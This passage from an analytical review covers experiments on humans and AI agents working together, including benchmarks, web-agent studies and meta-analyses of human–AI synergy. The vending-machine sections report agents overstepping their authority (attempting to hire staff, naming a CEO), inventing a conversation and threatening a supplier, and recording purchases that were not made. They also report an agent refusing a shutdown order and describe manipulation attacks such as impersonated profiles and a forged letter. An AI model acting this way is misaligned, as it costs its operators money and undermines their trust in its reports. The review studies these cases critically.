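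A fairer baseline would give the agent the user's facts at the start and then let it work alone. Wu and colleagues didn't report such a test, so it's unclear exactly how much of the gain comes from the user supplying withheld facts. The closest evidence is their experiment that limited GPT-4.1 to one kind of human input at a time. The table shows what percentage of the tasks GPT-4.1 had failed alone it solved with each kind of input.

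| Main difficulty of the task | Answers to questions only | Comments only | Approvals only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact only the user knows | 48 | 44 | 33 | 44 |
| An unstated requirement | 29 | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| Requirements from several people | 18 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Work that needs repeated checking | 14 | 31 | 17 | 24 |
| A goal that changes midway | 22 | 33 | 11 | 44 |

When the user held a missing fact, answers to questions rescued 48% of the failed tasks. Approvals alone rescued 33%, even though they aren't supposed to supply facts. The simulated user may have mentioned the fact while approving something, or the agent may have done better on a second run. If the second run explains most of the 33%, then the missing facts themselves rescued far fewer than 48% of the tasks.

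In the rest of the table, the best kind of input seems to depend on when the agent can use it. Answers worked best for unstated requirements, which an agent needs to know before it commits to a solution. Comments worked best when several people's wishes had to be reconciled or the work needed repeated checks, because there was then a draft to correct. In four of the five rows, allowing all three kinds of input did worse than the best single kind. Some of the groups are small, though (only 18 tasks had a changing goal), so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

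The experiment also included 35 tasks that involved an action requiring the user's permission. With approvals only, GPT-4.1 never took such an action without permission. With answers only or comments only, it stayed within its authority on just over half of the tasks. But approvals alone did not help it finish the job, and its average score on these tasks was lower (38.6%) than with all three kinds of input (47.4%).

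### Unrequested advice

Wu and colleagues tested the third level, with its one volunteered message, using GPT-4.1 on coding and research tasks. The agent solved 73 of 115 coding tasks, up from 60 under equal partnership, and 21 of 30 research tasks, up from 20. In coding, it solved 19 tasks that it had failed under equal partnership and failed six that it had solved. In research, it gained eight tasks and lost seven.

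A language model reviewed the 13 lost tasks and attributed seven to premature input and six to redundant or distracting input. Six of the seven premature cases were in research, and five of the six redundant or distracting cases were in coding. The model found no misleading messages, so correct advice had apparently done harm.

This may happen because the agent's instructions were to give high priority to anything the user volunteered. If a message about one detail arrives before the agent has a plan, the agent may build the whole plan around that detail. If the message concerns something the agent has already dealt with, the agent may redo finished work.

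This diagnosis is plausible but weakly supported. The reviewer never attributed a loss to an unrelated failure by the agent, though it had that option and some of the 13 tasks would presumably have failed on a second run anyway. It also examined only failures, so we don't know how often tasks succeeded after an equally early message. A better test would send the same message at different points in the same task, much as the drone researchers varied how often they prompted their operators.

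"Human-led" is also an overstatement, since it refers to a single message written in advance. A person actually leading the work would watch it and choose when to speak, which could avoid some of these losses or add new ones.

The user's manner also made a large difference. Wu and colleagues gave the simulated user three personalities in each domain, all with the same facts and authority. GPT-4.1's success rate varied between personalities by 63 points in bargaining, 33 in research and 22 in coding, but by less than 7 in the three customer-service domains. The user's share of the steps hardly changed, so the amount of input can't explain the variation.

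### When the person does the work

*ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of 436 tasks in 13 professional programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD, included tests in which agents worked with real experts. These tests covered only one program, the code editor VSCode, and two models, GPT-5 from August 2025 and the weaker Qwen2.5-VL. In one setting, an expert watched the agent, took over to fix serious errors, then handed back control. In the other, the agent could request help with a step, which the expert then carried out.

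The table shows the results for mid-level tasks, which are complete pieces of work within one program.

| Agent | Setting | Success | Interventions per task | Expert's working time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Alone | 26.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | Expert takes over | 73.3% | 2.9 | 47.5 seconds |
| GPT-5 | Agent asks | 33.3% | 0.3 | 2.7 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Alone | 6.7% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Expert takes over | 66.7% | 3.9 | 62.4 seconds |
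| Qwen2.5-VL | Agent asks | 13.3% | 0.2 | 2.6 seconds |

All the percentages are consistent with a set of 15 tasks. If there were 15, Qwen's tenfold improvement was from one solved task to ten.

In both settings the expert performed steps instead of giving advice, so the takeovers were overrides. With Qwen, the expert worked for about 62 seconds per task, not counting time spent watching. People who did mid-level tasks alone averaged 83 seconds across all 13 programs. The VSCode tasks may be quicker or slower than that average, but the expert probably did much of the work.

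The agent and expert together did worse than an expert would have done alone. The researchers had an expert complete each task to check the scoring, so a person can presumably solve nearly all of them. With takeovers, GPT-5 still failed about a quarter of the mid-level tasks and Qwen a third. On easy tasks, takeovers brought both agents to 100%, but the expert spent 16 seconds per task with GPT-5 and 21 with Qwen. A person takes about 15 seconds to complete the average easy task alone.

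The researchers could have measured the value of advice by having the expert say what was wrong and leaving the agent to fix it. That would distinguish an agent that lacks a piece of knowledge from one that can't reliably operate the program, because only the first would benefit much from the advice.

### Why agents seldom ask

Both agents could ask an expert for help at any time, but neither did on the easy tasks, where GPT-5 failed 44% of the time. On the mid-level tasks they asked only 0.2 to 0.3 times per task. Each agent apparently solved one more mid-level task than it had alone, which could easily be luck. The agents asked too rarely for this result to show much about how useful the help was.

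An agent that doesn't detect its own mistake has no reason to ask a person for help. *ProSoftArena* reports that Qwen drew the wrong structure for the molecule anthracene and declared the task complete. In another task, an agent inserted a row, failed to detect that the insertion had worked, and kept inserting rows until it ran out of steps.

The agents' instructions may also have contributed. The benchmark's published prompt for agents working alone gives them full permission to act and tells them to try several routes before giving up. If the researchers kept that wording when they added the option to ask, they were discouraging the behaviour they wanted to measure. They attribute the problem to poor self-assessment, but a test with different instructions would show how much of it comes from the model.

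In HAS-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 similarly delivered a proposal on 87% of the research tasks but solved none of them. The user contributed only 11% of the steps, the lowest share for any agent in any domain. But more contact with the user isn't enough. On coding tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, the user contributed 41% of the steps, and the agent solved two of the 115 tasks, the same number it solved alone.

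In both benchmarks, the agent judges when it is unsure. Robots with a calibrated threshold for asking for help rely less on that judgement.

### Asking after repeated failure

Another solution is to make the agent ask for help after it has failed a certain number of times. Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, tried this in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. Their agent uses the language model Qwen-plus to divide a goal into smaller tasks. A task that takes too many steps counts as a failure, and the agent tries again. Once consecutive failures exceed a limit, the agent calls a human expert. The researchers varied the limit and settled on three as a compromise between success and the burden on the expert.

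The value of waiting comes from what repeated failure reveals. Suppose the agent lacks essential knowledge for a share k of the smaller tasks and always fails at those, while each attempt at the others succeeds with probability q. After n failures in a row, the probability that the agent really needs help is

k / (k + (1 − k)·(1 − q)^n)

With k = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the probability that the agent can't do the task is 46% after one failure, 77% after three and 87% after four. An agent that calls the expert after the first failure will often ask about a problem it could have solved on the next attempt, while one that waits for ten failures wastes most of its attempts on tasks it can't do.

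The best limit therefore depends on how much harm a failed attempt does. In Minecraft it wastes some time, but an agent that has emailed the wrong person can't take the email back. Counting failures also works only if the agent recognises them. It would not have caught the wrong molecule, because the agent thought it had succeeded.

In the Minecraft experiment, the expert did give advice. Typical failures of the language model playing the game were trying to mine stone without a pickaxe, which the game doesn't allow, and searching the surface for stone when the best approach is to dig down. A second language model questioned the expert, turned the answers into a plan and added it to the first model's instructions. The researchers had trained this second model on general question-answering, without any Minecraft examples, so that it would learn to use an outside source of knowledge rather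 than memorise the game.

Wang and colleagues report that success rates rose by 32% on normal-difficulty tasks and by nearly 70% on hard ones, apparently in percentage points. The agent alone completed only 10% of the hard tasks. As in HAS-Bench, much of this gain probably comes from facts the agent didn't have. A planner that already knew the game's rules would need the expert less but might still benefit from advice on where to look.

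### When web users step in

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) observed ordinary use more closely in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. Twenty people each carried out 20 tasks on live websites with an agent. The researchers set ten of the tasks, and each person chose the other ten. Participants could pause the agent at any point, do some steps themselves and then let it continue.

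On the assigned tasks, people performed an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps and spent 24 of the 117 seconds. On their own tasks, they performed 0.9 of 7.0 steps and spent 14 of 86 seconds. These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's totals of 1,476 human steps and 2,748 agent steps, which put the human share of steps at about 35%, so the exact share is uncertain.

People stepped in when the agent made a mistake, got stuck in a loop, departed from what they wanted, or couldn't handle part of a page, such as a drop-down menu or a captcha. Some of their preferences emerged only during the task. Participants who asked the agent to buy toothpaste often didn't specify a brand until they saw it about to choose one they didn't want. A simulated user with a fixed list of requirements doesn't behave like this. An agent that asked all its questions at the start would miss such preferences because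 the user wouldn't have thought of them yet.

People differed a lot in how they intervened. Guo and colleagues sorted the participants statistically into four groups. One group almost never intervened. Another stepped in late and usually finished the task without giving control back. A third intervened often and alternated with the agent, and a fourth made short corrections earlier and then let the agent continue.

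The researchers then tested whether models could predict the steps at which a user would intervene. They report that training on these records improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. The most accurate trained model, a version of Gemma 27B, rose from 23.9% to 85.3%. But users intervened at only about one step in seven, so a program that always predicted "no intervention" would also score 85.3%.

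A more informative measure, called F1, combines the share of predicted interventions that really happened with the share of real interventions that the model predicted. It runs from 0 to 1. Among the commercial models, GPT-4o scored 0.20, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.29. The trained Gemma model scored 0.30. Predicting an intervention at every step would score 0.26, which is higher than GPT-4o and Claude. On a separate measure that penalises badly timed predictions, the trained model scored 0.30, twice the score for predicting an intervention at every step (0.15) but only slightly higher than Claude's (0.29).

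Even a perfect prediction of when users will intervene wouldn't show when an agent needs help, because users sometimes intervene unnecessarily and can overlook important mistakes.

Guo and colleagues also built an agent that prompted users only when a trained model predicted that they would intervene. Sixteen people tried it, and their ratings were on average 36.8% higher than those for the original agent. Only four of the sixteen had used both versions, and the researchers didn't assign people to versions at random. The ratings covered qualities such as effort, control and perceived speed. People might well prefer an agent that interrupts them less, even if it completes no more of their tasks correctly.

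## Customers and colleagues advising an AI shopkeeper

The people in the web experiment wanted their agents to succeed, and the simulated users in HAS-Bench have the same goal. A shop's customers also want low prices, so some of their advice will benefit them at the shop's expense. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, put a Claude model in this position by having it run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

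Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes about a month of trading in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, with instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It decided what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge. It could search the web, email suppliers and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent. The customers were Anthropic employees, who could message the agent on Slack.

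Many customers immediately tried to make the AI shopkeeper misbehave, mostly for fun. Anthropic didn't run a second shop whose agent received no messages, so there is no way to compare the agent's performance with and without advice. It also didn't count how much good and bad advice the agent received. The evidence consists of cases that the company chose to publish.

| Message from an employee | Good for the shop? | What the agent did | Cost or gain |
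|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for discounts and free goods | No | Issued discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted, gave away items from crisps to a tungsten cube | Lost revenue, total not published |
| Request for a tungsten cube | Yes, at the right price | Bought many cubes and sold them below cost | The steepest fall in the shop's value |
| Take pre-orders for special items | Probably | Announced a "Custom Concierge" service | Not published |
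| Offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink | Yes | Said it would keep the request in mind | Missed about $85, before delivery and labour |
| The $3 Coke Zero is next to a fridge where staff get it free | Yes | Changed nothing | Not published |
| Nearly all customers get the 25% staff discount | Yes | Announced an end to discount codes, then resumed them within days | A few days' savings at most |

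The cube request was a joke, but cubes became popular, so the customers were right about what would sell. The agent lost money because it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost.

Anthropic speculates that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. That would explain the discounts, but not Claude's failure to order the Irn-Bru, which a helpful assistant would presumably have done. Granting a discount took one message, while selling the Irn-Bru meant finding a supplier, placing an order and collecting the money. The employee who mentioned the free Coke Zero hadn't asked for anything, which may be why Claude didn't act on the comment.

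### What an interested person's advice is worth

Laboratory studies usually describe an advisor by how often they are right. In a shop, the agent also has to consider what the advisor would have said if the truth were different. By Bayes' rule, a message multiplies the odds that a proposal is good for the shop by

P(message | proposal is good) / P(message | proposal is bad)

A customer who wants a cheaper snack is about as likely to ask for a discount when it would hurt the shop as when it would help, so the agent learns almost nothing from the request about whether to grant it.

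The warning about the staff discount deserved far more weight because it came from an employee who could presumably have used the discount. Suppose employees object to 20% of the discounts that hurt the shop and 2% of those that help it. An objection then multiplies the odds that a discount is harmful by 10, raising a 50% probability to 91%.

An offer to buy something is easier to test. The agent could have asked the Irn-Bru customer for the $100 before ordering, so it didn't have to guess whether the customer was joking.

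### A warning that lasted a few days

The employee who questioned the discount pointed out that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". With those customers, a 25% staff discount is almost the same as cutting every price by a quarter, which removes the profit on anything marked up by less than a third. The agent called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would simplify its prices and drop the codes, but within days it was offering discount codes again.

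The person had noticed the error and knew the remedy, and the agent accepted the advice. But a shop makes the same decision repeatedly, so the agent has to keep following the advice. Anthropic says learning and memory were substantial problems for the agent, and customers kept making requests after the policy changed. Small error rates add up, as they do in a 20-step task. An agent that gets 20 discount requests a day and refuses 95% of them gives in at least once on 64% of days, and one that refuses 99% still gives in on 18% of days. One lapse can also lead to others, because customers cited discounts the agent had given other people to argue down their own prices.

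Blocking discount codes in the checkout software would have been more reliable than an announcement, because the agent would not have had to remember or defend the decision.

### The $1 truck

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines at several AI and technology companies, so not all of its cases come from Anthropic's office. The machines had more than 500 users and ran on six language models. No machine made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened.

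One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, launched a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1. A customer asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A second customer, called Ben in the report, then proposed to spend $1,000 on this credit. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit. When Ben asked it to recalculate, it agreed he should get $50,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying.

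Ben, a customer, did his arithmetic correctly on the terms the agent had offered, so checking his figures would have revealed no error. The agent needed to check why he was so keen to correct it. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000, though this was credit the shop owed rather than cash it had spent.

An earlier suggestion may have made things worse. A customer had asked the agent to put a trust score and a business score in every message, and Andon Labs observed that the agent seemed to focus far more on raising these scores than on making money. One piece of advice about goals can affect every later decision, as with the drone operators who could change their planner's goals.

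The same agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Then someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, and the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance. It estimated that the goods would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40, and mentioned a warning from "Craig", whom it described as a trusted advisor. It eventually cancelled the orders, which was helpful, though the savings were largely hypothetical because a person had to approve purchases and was very unlikely to have bought the truck. In its message, the agent still counted Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash.

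Andon Labs says reminding agents of their profit goal effectively counters exploitative requests, whether the reminder comes from its staff or from well-meaning customers. It gives no figures for how often reminders worked or how long their effect lasted. How long they lasted matters as much as how often they worked, because the staff discount came back quickly.

### What improved the shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* follow-up (December 2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. By then the business had machines in New York and London. Anthropic had switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and rewritten the instructions. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and take payment before placing an order. A second agent handled custom merchandise such as T-shirts. A third, Seymour Cash, acted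 as chief executive, setting sales targets and deciding on financial requests.

Anthropic counts fixed procedures among the changes that helped most. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent had to research the price and delivery time before quoting either. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Customers could still request products, but their enthusiasm no longer determined what the agent charged.

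The chief executive gets much less credit. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started to make money in spite of the chief executive. The chief executive and the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots, so the chief executive was poorly placed to catch the shopkeeper's mistakes. A sales planner who starts from the forecasting program's figure has similar trouble catching the program's mistakes.

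Anthropic judged that the procedures helped, but it did not run a controlled comparison. It kept changing the system throughout, and it says there was no clean break between the two phases. It also says its employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which would have reduced discounts even if the agent had been no better at refusing them. The company had machines in several offices, so it could have introduced the procedures in one office first and compared the results.

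### Who is entitled to decide

Some advice, such as a claim about what the law says, can be checked without knowing anything about the person who gives it. An engineer asked the shopkeeper to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. The shopkeeper and the chief executive were both ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The chief executive then cancelled the plan.

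Other messages matter only if the sender has the authority to decide. When staff voted on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed that a whole part of the organisation had backed "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. The agent accepted this without evidence. After someone then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", the agent announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to restore the intended one.

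The agent also overestimated its authority. After an employee reported thefts from the fridge, it tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed down when a colleague told it that it had no authority to hire anyone.

Better judgement can't help an agent identify people if it lacks the information to do so. Andon Labs' software showed its agents only the names of Slack users, so people were able to copy an employee's profile and persuade an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody got one, because a person had to approve the final purchase. Showing the agent each user's unique account number would have exposed the copied profile.

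An agent can also reject people it should believe, so making it suspicious of everyone would not be a good remedy. During the first phase, the shopkeeper invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed out that Sarah did not exist, the agent threatened to find another restocking service.

### The newsroom trial

As Anthropic's employees lost interest in tricking the agent, the company handed it to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tested the setups from both phases. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own. Within three weeks, the reporters had talked it into giving away its entire stock.

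Wilkins, in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, reports that the AI shopkeeper cut all its prices to zero and ordered a PlayStation 5 and live fish. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so presumably either somebody approved the purchase or the limit had changed. Slashdot's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, while Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, says the shop finished more than $1,000 in the red.

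A spending limit or a human check on purchases protects money the agent hasn't spent, but not goods already on the shelf if the agent can set their price to zero. A minimum price for each item, which only the owner could change, would have protected those too.

An agent's average performance is also a poor guide to how it will handle persistent adversaries. Tests of sycophancy on questions with known answers usually measure how often a model gives in. But the reporters could try one story after another and keep whatever worked, and a single success could change the price for everyone. These accounts don't give separate results for the two setups, so they don't show how much the second phase's improvements helped against determined opponents.

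### A forged letter

Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson now says he doesn't think humans could run the vending machine at Anthropic much better than the AI does. Lichtenberg (2026) reports this claim in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* without any accounts to support it, and Petersson's company builds such agents. Andon Labs' larger shop in San Francisco, also run by a Claude-based agent, had used up about $40,000 of its initial $100,000 by September 2026, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

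Lichtenberg also describes a new test of resistance to manipulation. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 *Fortune* journalists could ask an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to obtain supplies for the attendees. They tried to make it misbehave, but it refused to order firearms or marijuana. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel notepaper that named senior *Fortune* staff and told Vendo to treat a request as official, but Vendo rejected that too.

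It had more trouble with the volume of requests. It lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. An agent that can turn away a forger may still fail to carry out legitimate requests it has accepted.

One journalist told Vendo to shut itself down and hand control back to a human, and it refused. Refusing was right if the journalist had no authority over the agent, but refusing the same order from its owners would be a serious fault. The test didn't include a shutdown order from anyone entitled to give one, so it doesn't show whether Vendo would have obeyed.

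## What the pooled experiments on people and machines show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. It puts the experiments' results on a common scale and averages them. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the machine did alone and how well they did together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

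### One scale for every experiment

Some experiments count right answers, while others measure time or rate quality. To compare their results, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores among participants, with a correction for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a spread of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

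Many experiments tested several conditions, so the 106 experiments produced 370 of these differences, called effect sizes.

| Combination compared with | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The machine alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |

The first row measures synergy, which was clearly negative on average. The second row shows that the machines did help people. The third row measures how much people added to the machine, and its interval includes zero.

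Averaged across tasks, a pairing of a person and a machine can beat both people alone and machines alone, yet still do worse than the better of the two in each task, because the better party differs between tasks. For example, a pair can easily beat a weak machine in one task and lose to a strong one in the next.

### Who was better alone

The results depended heavily on which party was stronger.

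| Better alone | Effect sizes | g compared with the better of the two | g compared with the machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | −0.53 (−0.74 to −0.32) |
| Person | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 2.20 (1.64 to 2.76) |

Since beating a weaker machine is an easy test, the 0.46 is better evidence than the 2.20 that the two complemented each other.

The overall average of 0.30 compared with the machine alone therefore depends on which tasks researchers chose. The machine outperformed the human in about two thirds of the effect sizes. If the two group averages stayed the same, the overall average would turn negative once that share passed about four fifths, which could happen simply because machines improved.

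Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and participant pool for each task.

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The machine was equally accurate on both tasks, but adding people lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on the reviews and raised it by 17 on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

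A rough calculation fits this explanation. Suppose that the person's errors and the machine's are independent, and that the pair is always right when both are right and always wrong when both are wrong. Exactly one of them would then be right on about 48% of the reviews, and just over two thirds of the time it would be the machine. To reach 69% accuracy overall, the pair must have chosen the correct answer in about 60% of these cases, so people would have done better to defer to the machine every time. On the bird images, exactly one would be right about 36% of the time, and in 61% of those cases it would be the person. The pair must have chosen correctly in about 86% of them, which is better than always deferring or never deferring. Real errors probably overlap more than this, so the exact shares are uncertain.

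### Deciding and creating

Synergy also varied by type of task. It averaged −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) in decision tasks, where people chose from a set of options or gave a number, and 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) in creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the gain in creation tasks is not, and it comes from only 34 effect sizes.

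Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines an idea from a person with routine filling-in that a machine can do. A simpler explanation is that the machines were weaker at the creation tasks. Pairs beat the machine alone by 1.07 in creation tasks and by 0.22 in decisions, while their advantage over people alone was similar in both. Because the researchers analysed each factor separately, they can't tell whether creation tasks suit collaboration or happened to involve weaker machines.

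Among decision tasks, those that required a numerical answer had the lowest average synergy, −0.81, though this average comes from only 24 effect sizes. The result is discouraging for people who adjust numerical forecasts, but the merchants at the spare-parts chain improved on their algorithm.

### Who had the final say

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reexamined the same experiments in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only two of the 370 effect sizes came from systems in which the machine would act unless a person vetoed it. The meta-analysis is therefore almost entirely about machines advising people. It applies directly to planners who override a forecast and doctors who check a diagnosis, but much less to a robotaxi or chatbot that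 receives human advice and then makes the final decision.

When a person has the final say, they may reject a correct answer from a machine that is more accurate than they are. An agent that has the final say can ignore a poor advisor, so the average loss of 0.53 shouldn't be used to predict how advised agents will perform. But this protection depends on the agent's own judgement, and the small language models that followed a source with a stated accuracy of zero had very little protection.

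Three of the experiments assigned people and machines separate parts of the task in advance, and in one of these, people advised the machine. Lee and colleagues had physical therapists review an analysis of each patient and give a program feedback on particular features, which the program used in its assessment. The program was 87% accurate alone and 93% accurate with the feedback, while the therapists alone were 75% accurate. The therapists' feedback reduced the program's errors by nearly half, perhaps because they advised on parts of the problem instead of replacing the program's answer.

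In the second experiment, by Hemmer and colleagues, a program classified an image itself if its confidence was higher than its estimate of a person's, and otherwise passed the image to a person. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 75% for the program alone and 67% for people alone. In the third, Lai and colleagues had people edit machine-written summaries. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the unedited ones and 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves. The three experiments provide only four effect sizes, with an average synergy of 0.22 and an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so they don't show that dividing the work helps.

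A system can also leave the final choice to a person but limit the options. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires, choosing each action from a subset selected by the machine. Players with this support did about 30% better than players without it, and over 2% better than the machine alone, which itself did much better than unaided players. The gain over the machine is small, but in the 2024 analysis, most pairs in which the machine was better than the person did worse than the machine alone. Restricting the options presumably prevented many of the worst overrides while still allowing useful ones.

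### How much the average hides

The experiments varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular system. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in synergy reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance in sampling participants. The true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1 (variance 1.19), so if they follow a bell curve around the average of −0.23, about 42% are positive. Among the 315 effect sizes for accuracy in decision tasks, 140 (44%) were positive.

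Publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish some results more readily than others, doesn't seem to explain the negative average. Tests showed no clear sign of it for synergy, and removing any single paper left the average between −0.28 and −0.19. For the comparison with people alone, smaller and less precise experiments tended to show larger gains, so the 0.64 may be too high. Researchers may also study different tasks from the ones organisations use machines for, which could bias the results. All the experiments took place in laboratories or online.

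Average performance can also fail to reflect the main reason for keeping a person involved. A referee in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* objected that people supervise machines in high-stakes work to catch rare, serious errors, and that even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. The researchers responded by recommending measures that weight errors by severity, but they didn't have the data to recalculate their results that way. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't show how often people who lower average accuracy make up for it by preventing more serious errors.

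The machines in these experiments are old by now, with about 29% of the effect sizes involving simple statistical models and another 18% involving simulated machines. Average synergy rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in those from 2023. Over the same period, the combination's advantage over people alone stayed fairly stable, while its result against the machine alone rose from −0.21 to 0.67. This suggests that the later experiments paired people with relatively weaker machines. If so, part of the rise in synergy came from the choice of tasks rather than from better collaboration.

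### Learning from results

To know when to trust a machine, people need to find out when it was wrong. Berger and colleagues found that only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer during the main task. Participants typically made 30 decisions in one session without practice, whereas the Allegheny County call workers had years of experience making their decisions before they had a risk score.

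The reanalysis compared average synergy with and without this feedback.

| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Those in which the machine explained its output | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Berger and colleagues argue that an explanation directs people's attention to useful features of a case, but people need feedback to learn whether the machine handles those features well. This could explain why explanations made no difference overall in the 2024 analysis. There was no evidence that feedback helped in experiments without explanations.

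None of the experiments varied only feedback, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Both intervals in the feedback column also include zero. Feedback alone may not be enough, since the planners at the drug company eventually saw actual sales and still tended to repeat their worst adjustments. Only three of the ten studies with feedback tracked how people's use of the machine changed over time, which would be more direct evidence of learning.

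### Advice that is followed only sometimes

Most of these experiments involve separate decisions, but advice can also be part of a plan. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows how correct advice can do harm if the recipient follows only some of it.

In their example, going left at the first step leads to a safe reward of 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. An inexperienced user goes left at the first step and would choose at random at the second. An assistant recommends the best plan, which is to go right twice, and the user follows each suggestion with probability α. With probability 1 − α the user rejects the first suggestion and collects 0.5. With probability α the user reaches the second choice, where following the advice earns 1 and choosing at random earns 0 on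 average. The expected reward is

(1 − α)/2 + α²

This beats the user's original 0.5 only if α is above one half. A user who follows a quarter of the suggestions earns 0.44, less than with no help. For such a user, the assistant should recommend the safe path.

Dieckow and Murena then tested assistants that estimate how often a user accepts suggestions and plan accordingly. In a simulated navigation task, these assistants did better than one that always recommended the ideal action, especially when users accepted few suggestions. Performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how willing the user was to follow advice. The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would respond.

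The same calculation applies when a person advises a machine. A teacher who steers a learning agent towards a risky shortcut needs to know whether the agent will also follow the advice that gets it through safely. An agent that weighs each suggestion separately can end up following only half of a good plan, which may be worse than following its own.

### Newer evidence

The largest update is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI, such as language models and image generators. It pools 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61), but again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced this loss to −0.20.

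The synergy result is based on 54 experiments, while the comparison with people alone draws on 451. Most researchers still don't measure how well the machine performs by itself.

Some details differ from the 2024 results. Dividing the work between people and machines was associated with more synergy (p = 0.031), and explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). But when people were better than the machine, the combination did not beat them by a wide margin. Beating the person is synergy in that case, so the newer data give less support to the earlier finding that a stronger person gains from a weaker machine. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all these patterns as exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests.

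AI agents searched for the papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. The decisions of a model from a different company matched 90% of the sampled screening decisions and 83% of the sampled decisions based on full papers, and the model found no wrong figures in the data extracted from 30 papers. These checks are small, and two models can make the same mistake, but errors are less likely to have created the overall pattern because it agrees with the 2024 result.

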